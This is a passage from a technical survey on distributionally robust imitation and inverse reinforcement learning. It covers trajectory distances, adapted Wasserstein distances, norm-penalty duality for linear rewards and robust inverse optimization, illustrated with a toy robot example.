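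A distance can keep some tolerance for timing differences by penalizing them. Let the distance be the minimum, over all paths, of the sum of differences along the path plus a penalty c for every repeated element, and suppose that all rewards lie between −R and R. The return then changes by at most max(L, R/c) per unit of distance. This bound follows directly from the definition of a path and shows how much tolerance a given penalty allows. The triangle inequality still fails in Jain's example.

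Huey and colleagues found a related problem with using the distance as a reward for imitation. A learner can stay at an intermediate subgoal until the last few frames and still score well under time warping. It can also visit the subgoals in reverse order without penalty if the reward compares the two videos as unordered collections of frames. Their reward measures the probability that the learner has covered the demonstration's frames in order. On misaligned demonstrations of simulated robot-arm tasks, it achieved an average normalised return of 0.50, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method.

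For a ball around demonstrations, ignoring the order of steps is less of a problem than ignoring duration. Each trajectory can be treated as an unordered collection of T steps, with the distance between two trajectories defined as T times the Wasserstein distance between their collections. If the per-step reward is L-Lipschitz, the return changes by at most L per unit of this distance, because the sum of the rewards does not depend on their order. The distance is unsuitable for a reward that depends on the order of subgoals, because it is zero between trajectories that contain the same steps in different orders.

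### Weighing states against actions

A step contains a state and an action, often measured in different units. The usual distance between two steps is α times the distance between the states plus β times the distance between the actions. If the reward changes by at most L_s per unit of state distance and L_a per unit of action distance, its Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance is the larger of L_s/α and L_a/β.

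For example, suppose a car's reward falls by 1 for each metre it is off course and by 10 for each radian of steering. With α = β = 1, the constant is 10, and an adversary minimising the return changes only the steering. Raising β to 10 lowers the constant to 1, and changing the steering and moving the car then reduce the return equally per unit of distance.

Zhu and colleagues advise normalising mixed units so that no single coordinate dominates. This is a reasonable start, but the weights should also reflect which recordings are reliable. If the positions come from a poor GPS receiver and the commands from an exact log, β should be large, and an infinite β forbids any change in the actions.

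Discrete actions such as "wait" and "turn left" have no natural distance between them. A simple choice is 1 for different actions and 0 for equal ones, so that the sum metric counts the steps at which the actions differ. In behavioural cloning, changing the recorded action from a to a′ changes the loss by ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s). If a policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the adversary can replace the likelier action with the other to raise the loss by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, for a penalty of β. At 0.99 and 0.01, the loss rises by ln 99 ≈ 4.6 for the same penalty. A low β therefore pushes the learner towards less certain policies. If some actions resemble each other, such as steering north and north-east, a table of distances can assign smaller values to those pairs.

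Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, mention the same 0-or-1 distance as the simplest option for states in a small discrete environment. In continuous spaces it provides little information, because nearly all pairs of states differ and so have distance 1.

### Learned and task-specific distances

Straight-line distance can also mislead. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be one metre apart in a straight line but twenty metres apart on foot. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) learns a distance that reflects how an agent can move. It first trains a network on a small set of random movements to predict how often an agent that starts in state s and heads for a goal z will later visit state s₊. The prediction has the form φ(s)ᵀT(z)ψ(s₊), and the learned distance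 between states s and s′ is ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖.

In nearly deterministic environments, the frequency with which a goal-seeking policy moves from one state to a neighbouring one is provably approximately linear in φ. With this distance, the learner reached expert-level performance on simulated tasks from one or a few expert episodes that contained states but no actions.

PW-DICE, by Yan and colleagues, learns an embedding g in which states are close if one can reach the other along a recorded trajectory. Yan and colleagues also found that switching an existing imitation method between Euclidean and cosine distance changed its performance considerably.

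Both papers explain that many earlier methods were limited to Euclidean distance because they train a test function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 and enforce this bound by penalising its gradient, which measures change per unit of Euclidean distance. Yang and colleagues keep this approach but apply it in the learned space. Yan and colleagues instead optimise the transport plan directly, which works with any distance.

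Neither paper puts a Wasserstein ball around demonstrations, and using their distances to define one raises new problems. PW-DICE uses the transport cost R(s) + β‖g(s) − g(s′)‖², where R(s) is high for states the expert visits more often than the other recorded agents do. This cost is generally not zero when s = s′, so leaving a state unchanged would use up some of the adversary's allowed radius or add to it. Using the unsquared distance ‖g(s) − g(s′)‖ alone avoids this.

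An embedding may also map two states with different rewards to the same point. The reward then has no finite Lipschitz constant in the embedded distance, as with time warping. If embedded distances are always at least m times the original distances, with 0 < m < 1, a reward with Lipschitz constant L in the original distance has a constant of at most L/m in the embedded distance. The theorem of Yang and colleagues concerns visit frequencies and does not provide such an m.

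A distance based on movement is more suitable when the uncertainty is about what the demonstrator might have done differently. Straight-line distance better describes GPS error, because an error of one metre can put a recorded position on the wrong side of a wall.

*Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (Wu, Ning and Shi, 2025) adapts the distance to the task. It studies control of a linear system with unknown disturbances and measures the distance between two disturbance sequences z and z′ as ‖Λ(z − z′)‖, where Λ is a positive definite matrix. This is the same as applying Λ to the data and using the ordinary Wasserstein distance. An inner problem finds the robust controller for a given Λ, and an outer problem adjusts Λ to lower the controller's loss from a range of starting states. On a numerical example and an inventory problem, the resulting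 controllers outperformed those based on a Wasserstein ball that weights all directions equally.

For a linear reward, applying the same idea to feature totals changes the Lipschitz constant from ‖w‖ to ‖Λ⁻¹w‖. In the robot example, if Λ makes each added grass step count four times as much toward the distance, the constant for w = (1, −2) falls from √5 to √5/2. But at ε = 0.25 the adversary can then add only 0.0625 grass steps on average. A learner could make any policy look robust by multiplying Λ by ten and leaving the radius unchanged. Wu and colleagues therefore adjust the radius to Λ, so that the ball still contains the true distribution with high probability.

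### Plans that may not use the future

The Wasserstein distance pairs whole trajectories, so a transport plan can use information about how they end. Backhoff, Bartl and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating processes in adapted Wasserstein distance*, illustrate the consequences with a pair of two-step processes. In a numerical version of their example, process A always starts at 0.5 and then moves to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Process B is equally likely to start at 0.51 and move to 1 or to start at 0.49 and move to 0.

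The transport plan pairs trajectories that end at the same place, so the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. But the first position in B reveals the second, so someone who sees the start can always predict the end, whereas in A they would be right only half the time.

The adapted Wasserstein distance, also known as the nested distance, excludes plans of this kind. Let a plan pair the random trajectories X and Y. The plan is causal if, given the steps of X up to time t, the step Y_t is independent of the later steps of X. It is bicausal if the same holds with X and Y exchanged. The adapted distance is the smallest average ground distance over all bicausal plans. For two steps and the sum metric, this equals

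the minimum, over all plans between the first positions, of the average of |x₁ − y₁| + W(distribution of x₂ given x₁, distribution of y₂ given y₁).

In the example, the first positions are always 0.01 apart. Given the first position, the second is a fair coin flip in A and certain in B, so half the probability has to move a distance of 1. The adapted distance is 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51.

The adapted distance is a minimum over fewer transport plans, so it is at least as large as the ordinary distance, and the adapted ball of radius ε lies inside the ordinary ball of the same radius. The adapted ball leaves out distributions that differ only slightly in position from its center but in which early steps make later accidents predictable, such as one where a robot leans slightly to the left whenever it is about to slip.

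Whether this matters depends on the loss. For fixed weights w, the return and the maximum entropy loss are functions of a single trajectory, and their Lipschitz constants already limit the worst case in the ordinary ball. The adapted distance matters when evaluating the loss requires finding the best policy under each distribution Q. In the ordinary ball, the adversary could then choose a Q whose early steps reveal the future, and the best policy would use this information. Backhoff and colleagues explain that errors in such multistage problems are at most proportional to the adapted distance.

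For Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the current one, the adapted distance has a recursive form. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, use a discounted sum of the distances c(x, y) between states. The distance V(x, y) between a chain started in x and another started in y satisfies

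V(x, y) = c(x, y) + γ · min over p of the average of V(x′, y′) under p,

where p is a plan between the distributions of the next states x′ and y′. With c(x, y) = (1 − γ)|r(x) − r(y)|, this is the bisimulation metric, which computer scientists use to judge whether two systems behave alike. A learner that does not yet know the reward cannot use this c and has to compare the states in some other way.

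*Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the adapted distance to imitate demonstrations that have no recorded actions. The algorithm estimates the distance from sampled transitions and uses it as the loss for training the policy. It does not use the distance to define a ball around the demonstrations.

### Why recorded trajectories need smoothing

The learner cannot simply centre an adapted ball on the empirical distribution. If the states are continuous, no two demonstrations start in the same state, so in the empirical distribution the first state identifies the demonstration and determines the rest of the trajectory, as in process B. Backhoff and colleagues show that for this reason the empirical distribution generally does not approach the true one in adapted distance, however many trajectories the learner records.

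Suppose the first position is uniform between 0 and 1 and the second is 0 or 1 by an independent fair coin flip. Each first position in the data has only one recorded successor, but under the true distribution the successor is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The adapted distance between the data and the true distribution is therefore at least 0.5 for any number of recordings, so an adapted ball around the raw data needs at least that radius to contain the true distribution.

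Backhoff and colleagues solve this by dividing the state space into cells and moving every recorded state to the centre of its cell. Trajectories that pass through the same cells then share a history, and the data contain several possible continuations of it. For states between 0 and 1 and T = 2, the cells have width N^(−1/3), so 1,000 trajectories give ten cells per step. In the coin example, each first cell would hold about 100 recordings, and the estimated probability of the coin would typically be off by about 0.04.

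The adapted distance to the truth then goes to zero as N grows. If the next state's distribution changes smoothly with the past, the rate is nearly the same as for the ordinary distance. A handful of demonstrations is too few for this method. With N = 4, T = 4 and one-dimensional states, the formula gives a width of 0.76, so only one cell fits. If the process is Markov, Backhoff and colleagues can pool trajectories by their current state alone, which needs far less data.

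Another solution is to add Gaussian noise to both the empirical and the true distribution. Wang (2026), in *Limit distributions and bootstrap for smooth adapted Wasserstein distances*, proves for trajectories in a bounded region that the adapted distance between the smoothed distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/√N when the amount of noise is fixed. Wang also derives the distribution of the error and shows how to estimate it by resampling whole trajectories. *The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance* (2025) contrasts smoothing with the cell method, whose rate of convergence worsens as states gain dimensions and trajectories get longer. Wang's results concern the smoothed process, however, and more data does not reduce the difference between it and the true process.

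*Convergence of Adapted Smoothed Empirical Measures* (Hou, 2024) combines cells with noise. Using cells alone reduces the number of distinct trajectories, and adding noise can then produce as many as the user wants.

Robust optimization with an adapted ball is tractable at least for multistage linear problems. *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024) shows that it then amounts to minimising the average cost over the sample plus a norm penalty. It lists general convex objectives and stochastic control, the setting closest to learning from demonstrations, among the open problems.

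## Linear rewards: turning the worst case into a penalty

For a linear reward, the simplest ground metric is a norm of the difference between two feature totals. With this metric and no restriction on the support, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball equals the average over the demonstrations plus a penalty on the size of w.

### A price on distance

The general tool is a duality theorem. For ε > 0 it replaces the adversary's search over distributions with a search over a single number λ:

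worst-case expected loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/N) Σᵢ sup over τ′ in Ξ of [ℓ(τ′) − λ·d(τ′, τᵢ)] }.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove this for numerical vectors in a convex support, when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Kuhn and colleagues report that later work extended it to much more general spaces. The ground distance can also be any non-negative, lower semicontinuous function that is zero only between identical points. Different trajectories with the same feature total are at distance zero here, which breaks that last condition, so from now on the data point is the feature total.

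The penalty can be derived informally from the transport plan. The adversary takes the weight 1/N of each demonstration and spreads it over new trajectories, subject to a limit of ε on the average distance moved. We can replace this limit with a penalty by subtracting λ times the average distance from the adversary's objective and adding the constant λε, where λ ≥ 0. For any plan that satisfies the original limit, the amount subtracted is at most λε, so the objective does not decrease. The penalized problem is therefore at least as favourable to the adversary as the original one for every λ ≥ 0.

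Once the shared limit is removed, each demonstration's weight can move independently to wherever the loss minus the penalty is highest, which gives the N separate suprema in the formula.

The last step is to show that the two problems have the same value for some λ. Let v(ε) be the worst-case loss at radius ε. If one distribution is allowed at radius ε₁ and another at ε₂, an equal mixture of them is allowed at the midpoint, so v is concave. At any ε > 0, a concave function has a straight line that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The best λ is the slope of this line, which is the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the radius, and this choice makes the two problems equal.

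In the robot example, let w = (1, −2), with the negative return as the loss, the sum of absolute differences as the distance, and totals between 0 and 4. Up to ε = 3.5, the adversary adds grass steps, which lowers the return by 2 per unit, so λ = 2. By then every walk has four grass steps, and the mean return has fallen from 2.5 to −4.5. The adversary then removes progress, which lowers the return by only 1 per unit, so λ = 1. At ε = 7, all the probability is on the worst walk, which has a return of −8, and λ = 0. The radius of 8 mentioned earlier is enough for any set of recordings, but these four need only 7.

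### The lowest mean return

Suppose now that the support is unrestricted, so a feature total can be any vector of real numbers. The penalty uses the dual norm, which is defined for any norm ‖·‖ as

‖w‖_* = the largest value of w·u over all vectors u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

This is the Lipschitz constant of the return. As before, it is the largest absolute weight if the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, and the Euclidean length of w if the distance is Euclidean. If the distance is the largest absolute difference, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.

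With Φ̄ the mean feature total of the demonstrations, the lowest mean return in the ball is

w·Φ̄ − ε‖w‖_*.

The possible mean totals within the ball are exactly Φ̄ + m with ‖m‖ ≤ ε. Moving the demonstrations by an average distance of ε cannot shift their mean by more than ε, and the adversary can reach any shift m up to that size by adding m to every demonstration's total. The lowest value of w·m over these shifts is −ε‖w‖_*, by the definition of the dual norm.

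Duality gives the same answer. If λ is below ‖w‖_*, the adversary gains without limit by moving further away, so the supremum is infinite. If λ is at least ‖w‖_*, the adversary gains nothing by moving. The dual objective is therefore minimized at λ = ‖w‖_*, the smallest value that keeps the supremum finite.

At ε = 0.25 and w = (1, −2), the sum distance gives a worst-case return of 2.5 − 0.25 × 2 = 2.0, which the adversary reached earlier by adding one grass step to demonstration 2. The Euclidean distance gives a lower value, 2.5 − 0.25 × √5 ≈ 1.94, because it treats combined changes as smaller. Going from (4, 0) to (3, 2) lowers the return by 5 and covers a distance of √5 ≈ 2.24 instead of 3. The adversary can make this change to about 45% of the second demonstration's weight without exceeding ε.

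Kuhn and colleagues state that for any convex loss on an unrestricted support, the worst case equals the average loss plus ε times the loss's Lipschitz constant. On a restricted support, this sum is an upper bound on the worst case. The formula for the mean return is the linear case of their theorem, applied to feature totals. They state the theorem without reference to demonstrations.

### Whether a worst distribution exists

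For a linear loss, a worst distribution always exists, and shifting every demonstration by the same vector produces one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that, under their convexity conditions, one exists whenever the loss is concave or the support is closed and bounded. For a concave loss, a worst distribution needs only N points, one for each demonstration.

They also give an example with no worst distribution, which translates easily to the robot. Suppose the loss is the number of grass steps beyond the first, the only demonstration has no grass steps, and ε = 0.5. Moving probability 0.5/n to a walk with n grass steps uses the whole budget and gives an expected loss of 0.5 − 0.5/n. This approaches 0.5 as n grows, but no distribution reaches it, because the first grass step always adds distance without adding to the loss. If the walk has only four steps, the adversary does best with n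 = 4, which gives a probability of 1/8 and an expected loss of 0.375. This worst distribution needs two points, although there is only one demonstration.

When the loss is linear and the support unrestricted, the shifted demonstrations attain the worst case. A linear loss is convex, so Kuhn and colleagues go too far when they write that no distribution ever attains the worst case under a convex loss and unrestricted support.

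The example has no worst distribution, but its worst-case value is still finite, and the learner can still minimise it. The drawback is that nobody can inspect a single worst set of demonstrations to judge whether the adversary's changes are plausible.

### Robust maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In the maximum entropy model with certain outcomes, the loss on a demonstration is log Z(w) − w·Φ(τ). For fixed w, the first term is the same for every trajectory and the second is linear in the feature total. The worst-case loss is therefore

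log Z(w) − w·Φ̄ + ε‖w‖_*.

This is the ordinary objective with a norm penalty. It is convex in w, and the penalty adds almost no computation, because most of the computation goes into Z(w) and its gradient. The formula follows from the general theorem and is not a published result on demonstrations.

The penalty also loosens the matching of features. The robust learner ends up with the highest-entropy distribution whose mean feature total is within ε of the recorded one. To see why, suppose the adversary moves first and fixes the mean total at Φ̄ + m. The learner's best reply is the ordinary maximum entropy fit to that mean, and its loss equals the entropy of the fitted distribution. The adversary therefore picks the mean whose fitted distribution has the highest entropy. By a minimax theorem, letting the adversary move first does not change the value of the game, because the objective is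 convex in w and linear in m, and the allowed shifts m form a closed and bounded set.

Statisticians knew this relaxation before Wasserstein balls became popular. In *Performance Guarantees for Regularized Maximum Entropy Density Estimation*, Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2004) let the expected features deviate from their recorded averages, to reduce overfitting when there are very many features. They showed that this is equivalent to minimising the log loss plus a penalty, and proved that the resulting estimates are almost as good as the best possible. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) covered a general family of convex constraints and penalties. They applied their work to the geographical distribution of species. If trajectories replace locations on the map, the method becomes the robust learner above, with the radius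 ε as the allowed deviation.

In the simplest case, a robot takes a single step, and the only feature is 1 if the step makes progress and 0 otherwise. If the step makes progress in 90% of the recordings, the ordinary fit is w = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. At ε = 0.1, the robust fit matches a mean of 0.8 instead, so w = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. From ε = 0.4 onwards, the tolerance includes the mean of 0.5 that random behaviour would produce, so w is zero. In general, the robust learner returns w = 0 whenever the ball includes the mean feature total of completely random behaviour.

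When actions have random outcomes, the approximate model multiplies exp(w·Φ(τ)) by the transition probabilities, which adds a term to the loss that depends on the trajectory but not on w. An ordinary fit can ignore this term, but an adversary could exploit it by moving probability to trajectories with very unlikely transitions, which would make the simple penalty wrong. The formula above holds if the learner removes the term before taking the worst case.

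### How the distance shapes the weights

The choice of norm determines which weights shrink. The table shows results for the four-step robot under three distances at ε = 0.25. The third column uses the fixed weights w = (1, −2), and the last gives the robust maximum entropy fit.

| Distance between feature totals | Penalty | Lowest mean return | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness (ε = 0) | None | 2.5 | (1.95, −1.95) |
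| Sum of absolute differences | ε × largest absolute weight | 2.0 | (1.69, −1.69) |
| Euclidean | ε × Euclidean length of w | 1.94 | (1.59, −1.59) |
| Largest difference | ε × sum of absolute weights | 1.75 | (1.47, −1.47) |

In all three robust fits, the adversary can reach the worst case by changing the second demonstration from (4, 0) to (3, 1). The distance between these is 2, √2 or 1, depending on the fit, so the adversary can make the change with probability 1/8, about 0.18 or 1/4, respectively. Since (3, 1) is a walk the robot can make, limiting the support to such walks would not change these fits.

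Suppose the robot also turns left or right at each step, and the recordings contain nine left turns and seven right turns. This third feature is almost irrelevant, and the ordinary fit gives left turns a weight of ln(9/7) ≈ 0.25. With the largest-difference distance, the weight becomes zero because an even split of eight left and eight right turns is within the tolerance. With the sum distance, it stays at 0.25 because the adversary uses the whole budget on the two larger weights. The Euclidean distance lowers it to 0.23. The largest-difference distance therefore suits a learner who wants to discard weak features, while the sum distance mainly limits the strongest ones.

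The distance can also reflect how reliable each measurement is. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2020) describes an older result of this kind for linear regression, by Xu and colleagues. If an adversary can change the recorded values of predictor j by a vector of length up to cⱼ, the worst case adds a penalty equal to the sum, over all predictors, of cⱼ times the absolute value of the predictor's coefficient. For demonstrations, a distance that divides the difference in each feature j by cⱼ and takes the largest result gives the same kind of penalty on w. An unreliable grass sensor then calls for a larger c on grass, which increases the penalty on the grass weight.

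The fits in the table all weigh one progress step equally against one grass step, so they rank policies the same way. They differ only in how consistently the demonstrator would act on this preference under each fit.

The ranking can change when the ordinary weights are unequal. With the false grass step removed, the mean total is (3.5, 0.25) and the ordinary fit is (1.95, −2.71), so the learner would give up a progress step to avoid a grass step. With the sum distance and ε = 0.25, the robust fit is (1.95, −1.95), so the learner is indifferent to that trade.

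The penalty also helps when the recordings contain no grass steps. In that case, no finite grass weight is best for the ordinary fit. The robust fit with the sum distance and ε = 0.25 gives (1.95, −2.71), the same weights the ordinary fit would give if one of the four demonstrations had contained a single grass step.

It is less successful with features that never vary, such as the total number of steps, because the likelihood does not determine their weights. The Euclidean and largest-difference penalties set such a weight to zero, while the sum distance still allows any value between −1.69 and 1.69. The zero result also requires an unrestricted support, which lets the adversary use a four-step walk whose step count is 5. If the support contains only real walks, that feature cannot change and its weight is not penalized.

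### When robustness leaves the answer unchanged

In maximum entropy learning, the length of w has a meaning because longer vectors describe more consistent behaviour. Other methods fix the length by convention, so the penalty can lose its effect.

The suboptimality loss is the best expected return available under w minus the return of the demonstration. It is zero at w = 0, so a learner that only minimised this loss could choose the zero reward. A common remedy is to fix the size of w. On an unrestricted support, the worst-case loss is the average suboptimality plus a penalty of ε‖w‖_*. If the learner normalises w so that ‖w‖_* = 1, the penalty is ε for every candidate. The robust and ordinary problems then have the same solutions at every radius, and robustness only adds ε to the certificate.

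Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn published the general form of this observation. When the loss is convex in the data, the support is unrestricted and the Lipschitz constant does not depend on the decision, the robust problem and the sample average have the same minimisers. Their example is a newsvendor who orders stock before knowing the demand. They suggest that the shared minimisers may explain why minimising the sample average does surprisingly well on new data in such problems. The result for normalised rewards follows directly.

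Feature matching has the same property. Let Φ_π be the expected feature total of a policy π. Suppose the learner does not know w and picks the policy with the smallest worst-case gap in return over all weights with ‖w‖_* ≤ 1. That gap is ‖Φ̄ − Φ_π‖. An adversary who can also shift Φ̄ by up to ε will shift it directly away from Φ_π, which increases the gap to ‖Φ̄ − Φ_π‖ + ε. The increase is the same for every policy, so their ranking does not change. Apprenticeship learning in the style of Abbeel and Ng, with Euclidean distance and Euclidean-bounded weights, is an example.

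In both cases the ordinary answer is already robust at every radius, so a larger ball does not select a different reward. The enlarged certificate is still useful to someone who has to deploy the policy, because it covers errors in the demonstrations.

### Normalising in a different norm

The robot example shows how much the convention matters. Here the corrected mean is (3.5, 0.25), the best available total is (4, 0), and we use the sum distance with ε = 0.5. For w = (a, −b) with a and b non-negative, the average suboptimality is 0.5a + 0.25b.

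If the learner fixes the largest absolute weight (the dual norm for this distance) at 1, the best reward is (0, −1) both without robustness, where its loss is 0.25, and with it, where its loss is 0.75. If the learner instead makes the absolute weights sum to 1, the best reward without robustness is still (0, −1), which depends only on grass. With robustness, the best reward is (½, −½), which gives progress and grass equal importance. Its worst-case loss is 0.625, compared with 0.75 for (0, −1).

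The reason is that rescaling w does not change its preferences, but it does change the loss. If n(w) is the norm that the learner sets to 1, robust learning looks for the direction that minimises

(average suboptimality + ε‖w‖_*) / n(w).

When n is the dual norm, the second part equals ε. With any other norm, the penalty favours directions whose dual norm is small relative to n. This preference comes from the two norms, not the demonstrations, so relying on the result requires a reason for choosing that normalisation.

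The convex method of Zhu and colleagues, which builds on Ng and Russell's, does not fix a norm. It limits the reward of each state to an interval and penalises the sum of the absolute rewards, to favour rewards that are zero in most states. They compute the penalty weight above which the zero reward is optimal, and suggest searching for a weight just below it. This can find a simple reward, but it would be a poor rule for choosing a radius, because the weight at which the reward becomes zero does not estimate the error in the recordings. Their loss also depends on the observed policy rather than on feature totals, so their penalty does not correspond exactly to a Wasserstein ball.

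### Limits on what the adversary can change

A bounded support restores an effect even when the learner normalises in the dual norm, provided that the adversary runs into the bounds. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an exact formula when linear inequalities CΦ ≤ d describe the support. For the negative return, the worst case is the minimum of

λε + (1/N) Σᵢ [−w·Φᵢ + γᵢ·(d − CΦᵢ)]

over λ and vectors γᵢ ≥ 0 that satisfy ‖Cᵀγᵢ + w‖_* ≤ λ for every demonstration. Here Φᵢ is the feature total of demonstration i, and d − CΦᵢ is the room left before it reaches each bound. A positive entry in γᵢ lowers the price λ that the learner has to pay for distance, in exchange for a charge on the remaining room. If all the γᵢ are zero, the formula reduces to the norm penalty. With the sum or largest-difference distance, it is a linear program.

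To see how this affects the choice of reward, suppose the lawn borders only the first step, so a walk has at most one grass step, which the robot can avoid. The recordings have a mean total of (3.75, 0.5). Because progress is good and grass is bad, the progress weight can't be negative and the grass weight can't be positive. The largest absolute weight is set to 1. Without robustness, the best reward is (1, 0), with a loss of 0.25, while (0, −1) has a loss of 0.5.

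At ε = 1 with the sum distance, the adversary can raise the loss of (1, 0) by 1, to 1.25. Under (0, −1), the adversary can add only 0.5 grass steps per walk on average, because each walk can have at most one, so the loss can reach at most 1.0. The robust learner therefore switches to (0, −1), which has the lower worst-case loss.

This effect is real but not obviously an improvement. The new reward fits the recordings less well, and it is selected because the adversary can do little to worsen that fit. Combining a large radius with a bounded support favours features that cannot vary much. If the bounds come from the physics of the task, the worst-case value is still a tighter certificate than the norm penalty, but this does not imply that the selected reward is closer to the demonstrator's.

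### Nonlinear losses

A nonlinear loss does not necessarily make the penalty vary with the weights. For example, a learner might ignore suboptimality below some tolerance and count only the excess. This loss is convex, and far from the data it is as steep as the linear one, so its Lipschitz constant is still ‖w‖_*. On an unrestricted support, the penalty is again ε for all normalised weights.

When the loss levels off, the penalty depends on how the demonstrations are spread out and not just on the dual norm of w. Let s be the suboptimality of a demonstration and take the loss 1 − e^(−s), which treats very bad demonstrations almost alike. With the original four demonstrations, the sum distance and ε = 0.25, the worst case adds 0.197 to the average loss for w = (1, 0) but only 0.158 for w = (1, −1), although both vectors have dual norm 1. The penalties differ because the loss is steepest for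 perfect demonstrations. Two of the four are perfect under (1, 0), where the adversary gains most by making each of them slightly worse, but only one is perfect under (1, −1).

These figures are for the robot, but there is also general theory for nonconvex losses. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) studies when the worst case still equals the average loss plus a multiple of the radius. Earlier conditions required the loss to reach its greatest steepness infinitely far from the data, or exactly at a point where it has a derivative. The paper requires this only approximately. It also replaces the usual Lipschitz constant with one that depends on the recorded data and can be smaller. Two rewards with the same dual norm can then have different penalties, so normalising w no longer guarantees that the ordinary and robust answers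 agree.

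## Learning an objective from imperfect choices: an exact convex program and its limits

The robot's walks have all taken place in one garden, so the best available return under given weights was a fixed number. Demonstrations often come from different situations, where the best available return differs. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, handle this case for any agent that repeatedly solves an optimization problem. They prove that if the candidate objectives are linear, finding the one that does best in the worst case over a Wasserstein ball amounts to solving a finite convex program. The adversary can change both situations and choices, within the constraints on each.

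An agent receives a signal u, such as today's prices, and picks a response x from a feasible set X(u) to minimise a cost F(u, x). For a demonstrator, this cost is the negative return. An observer knows X(u) but not F, has records of N signals and responses, and wants to find parameters θ for which the cost F_θ explains the responses. The records are imperfect if sensors distort them or if the agent settles for a response that is good but not optimal. Even perfect records may not fit any F_θ, because the true cost can lie outside the class of costs the observer considers.

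### How badly a candidate cost explains a choice

The table defines four losses. Its last column uses a cost of 3(x − 2)² for a response x between 0 and 4, a recorded response of 3, and δ = 1.

| Loss | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | smallest ‖x − y‖² over all responses y that are optimal under F_θ | 1 |
| Suboptimality | F_θ(u, x) minus the lowest F_θ(u, y) over y in X(u) | 3 |
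| First-order | largest ∇F_θ(u, x)·(x − y) over y in X(u) | 18 |
| Bounded rationality | suboptimality loss minus δ, or zero if that is negative | 2 |

The predictability loss matches the observer's aim most directly, but minimising its average is NP-hard even for linear costs, so no known algorithm solves all such problems in reasonable time. The suboptimality loss, which this paper introduced, is much easier to minimise. If F_θ is linear in θ, the loss is a maximum of linear functions of θ and therefore convex.

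For a convex, differentiable cost, the losses satisfy

first-order loss ≥ suboptimality loss ≥ (κ/2) × predictability loss,

where κ ≥ 0 measures how strongly the cost curves. The left inequality holds because a convex cost lies above its tangent at x, so the tangent overstates how much the agent could have saved. The right one holds because the cost rises by at least (κ/2)‖x − y‖² when the agent moves from the best response y to x. In the example κ = 6, and the two sides of the right inequality are equal.

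A linear cost has κ = 0, so the suboptimality loss gives no bound on the error in predicted responses. For example, with a cost of 0.01x and a recorded response of 4, the suboptimality loss is 0.04, but the predictability loss is 16. The first-order and suboptimality losses are equal for linear costs.

The bounded rationality loss suits an agent who accepts any response within δ of the lowest cost. It is appropriate when the observer wants to predict these imperfect responses, but not when sensor errors make the recorded responses look suboptimal, because the observer should then try to predict the clean responses behind them. An observer who doesn't know δ, but is sure the data have no other flaws, can estimate it by choosing θ to minimise the largest suboptimality loss in the records.

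### Conditional value-at-risk

An average can hide a few very large losses. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore allow the observer to minimise the conditional value-at-risk, which is roughly the average loss over the worst share α of cases. Its exact definition is

CVaR_α = minimum over τ of { τ + (1/α) E[max(ℓ − τ, 0)] }.

Under w = (1, −2), the robot's four demonstrations have suboptimality losses of 2, 0, 1 and 3. At α = 1, the conditional value-at-risk is the mean of all four losses, 1.5. At α = 1/2, it is the mean of the two largest, 2.5, and at α = 1/4, it is the largest loss, 3.

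A smaller α also makes the same radius more damaging. With the sum distance, ε = 0.25 and α = 1/4, the adversary uses the whole budget to add one grass step to demonstration 4. This raises the conditional value-at-risk from 3 to 5, but the same budget could raise the mean by only 0.5. By the general theorem for convex losses, the penalty for the suboptimality loss on an unrestricted support grows from ε‖w‖_* to ε‖w‖_*/α.

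### The program for linear costs

Suppose the cost is θ·x, the possible signals u are those with Cu ≥ d, and the feasible responses x to a signal u are those with Wx ≥ Hu + h. The theorem also covers more general convex constraints. The ground metric is a norm of the difference between two pairs (u, x).

For a fixed θ, the suboptimality loss is concave in the pair (u, x). The average of the best responses to two signals is a feasible response to the average signal, so the lowest cost for that signal is at most the average of the two lowest costs. The lowest cost is therefore convex in u, and subtracting it from θ·x leaves a concave function. For each record, the adversary then maximises a concave function over a convex set, and duality turns this maximum into a minimum. The observer also minimises, so the two problems merge into one. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*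 (2026) relies on the same conditions for a finite convex program: a loss that is convex in the decision and piecewise concave in the data, and a convex support.

For the mean loss and feasible records, the program is to minimise

ελ + (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ

over θ in the search space Θ, λ ≥ 0, numbers rᵢ and non-negative vectors gᵢ, pᵢ and qᵢ, subject to three conditions for each record i:

θ = Wᵀgᵢ,

pᵢ·(Cuᵢ − d) + (qᵢ + gᵢ)·(Wxᵢ − Huᵢ − h) ≤ rᵢ,

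‖(Cᵀpᵢ − Hᵀ(qᵢ + gᵢ), Wᵀ(qᵢ + gᵢ))‖_* ≤ λ.

The variables have the following roles:

- λ is the price of distance, and rᵢ bounds what the adversary can get from record i after paying that price.
- gᵢ measures how good the best response is. If θ = Wᵀgᵢ, then gᵢ·(Huᵢ + h) is never above the lowest available cost, so gᵢ·(Wxᵢ − Huᵢ − h) is at least the suboptimality loss. The best gᵢ makes them equal.
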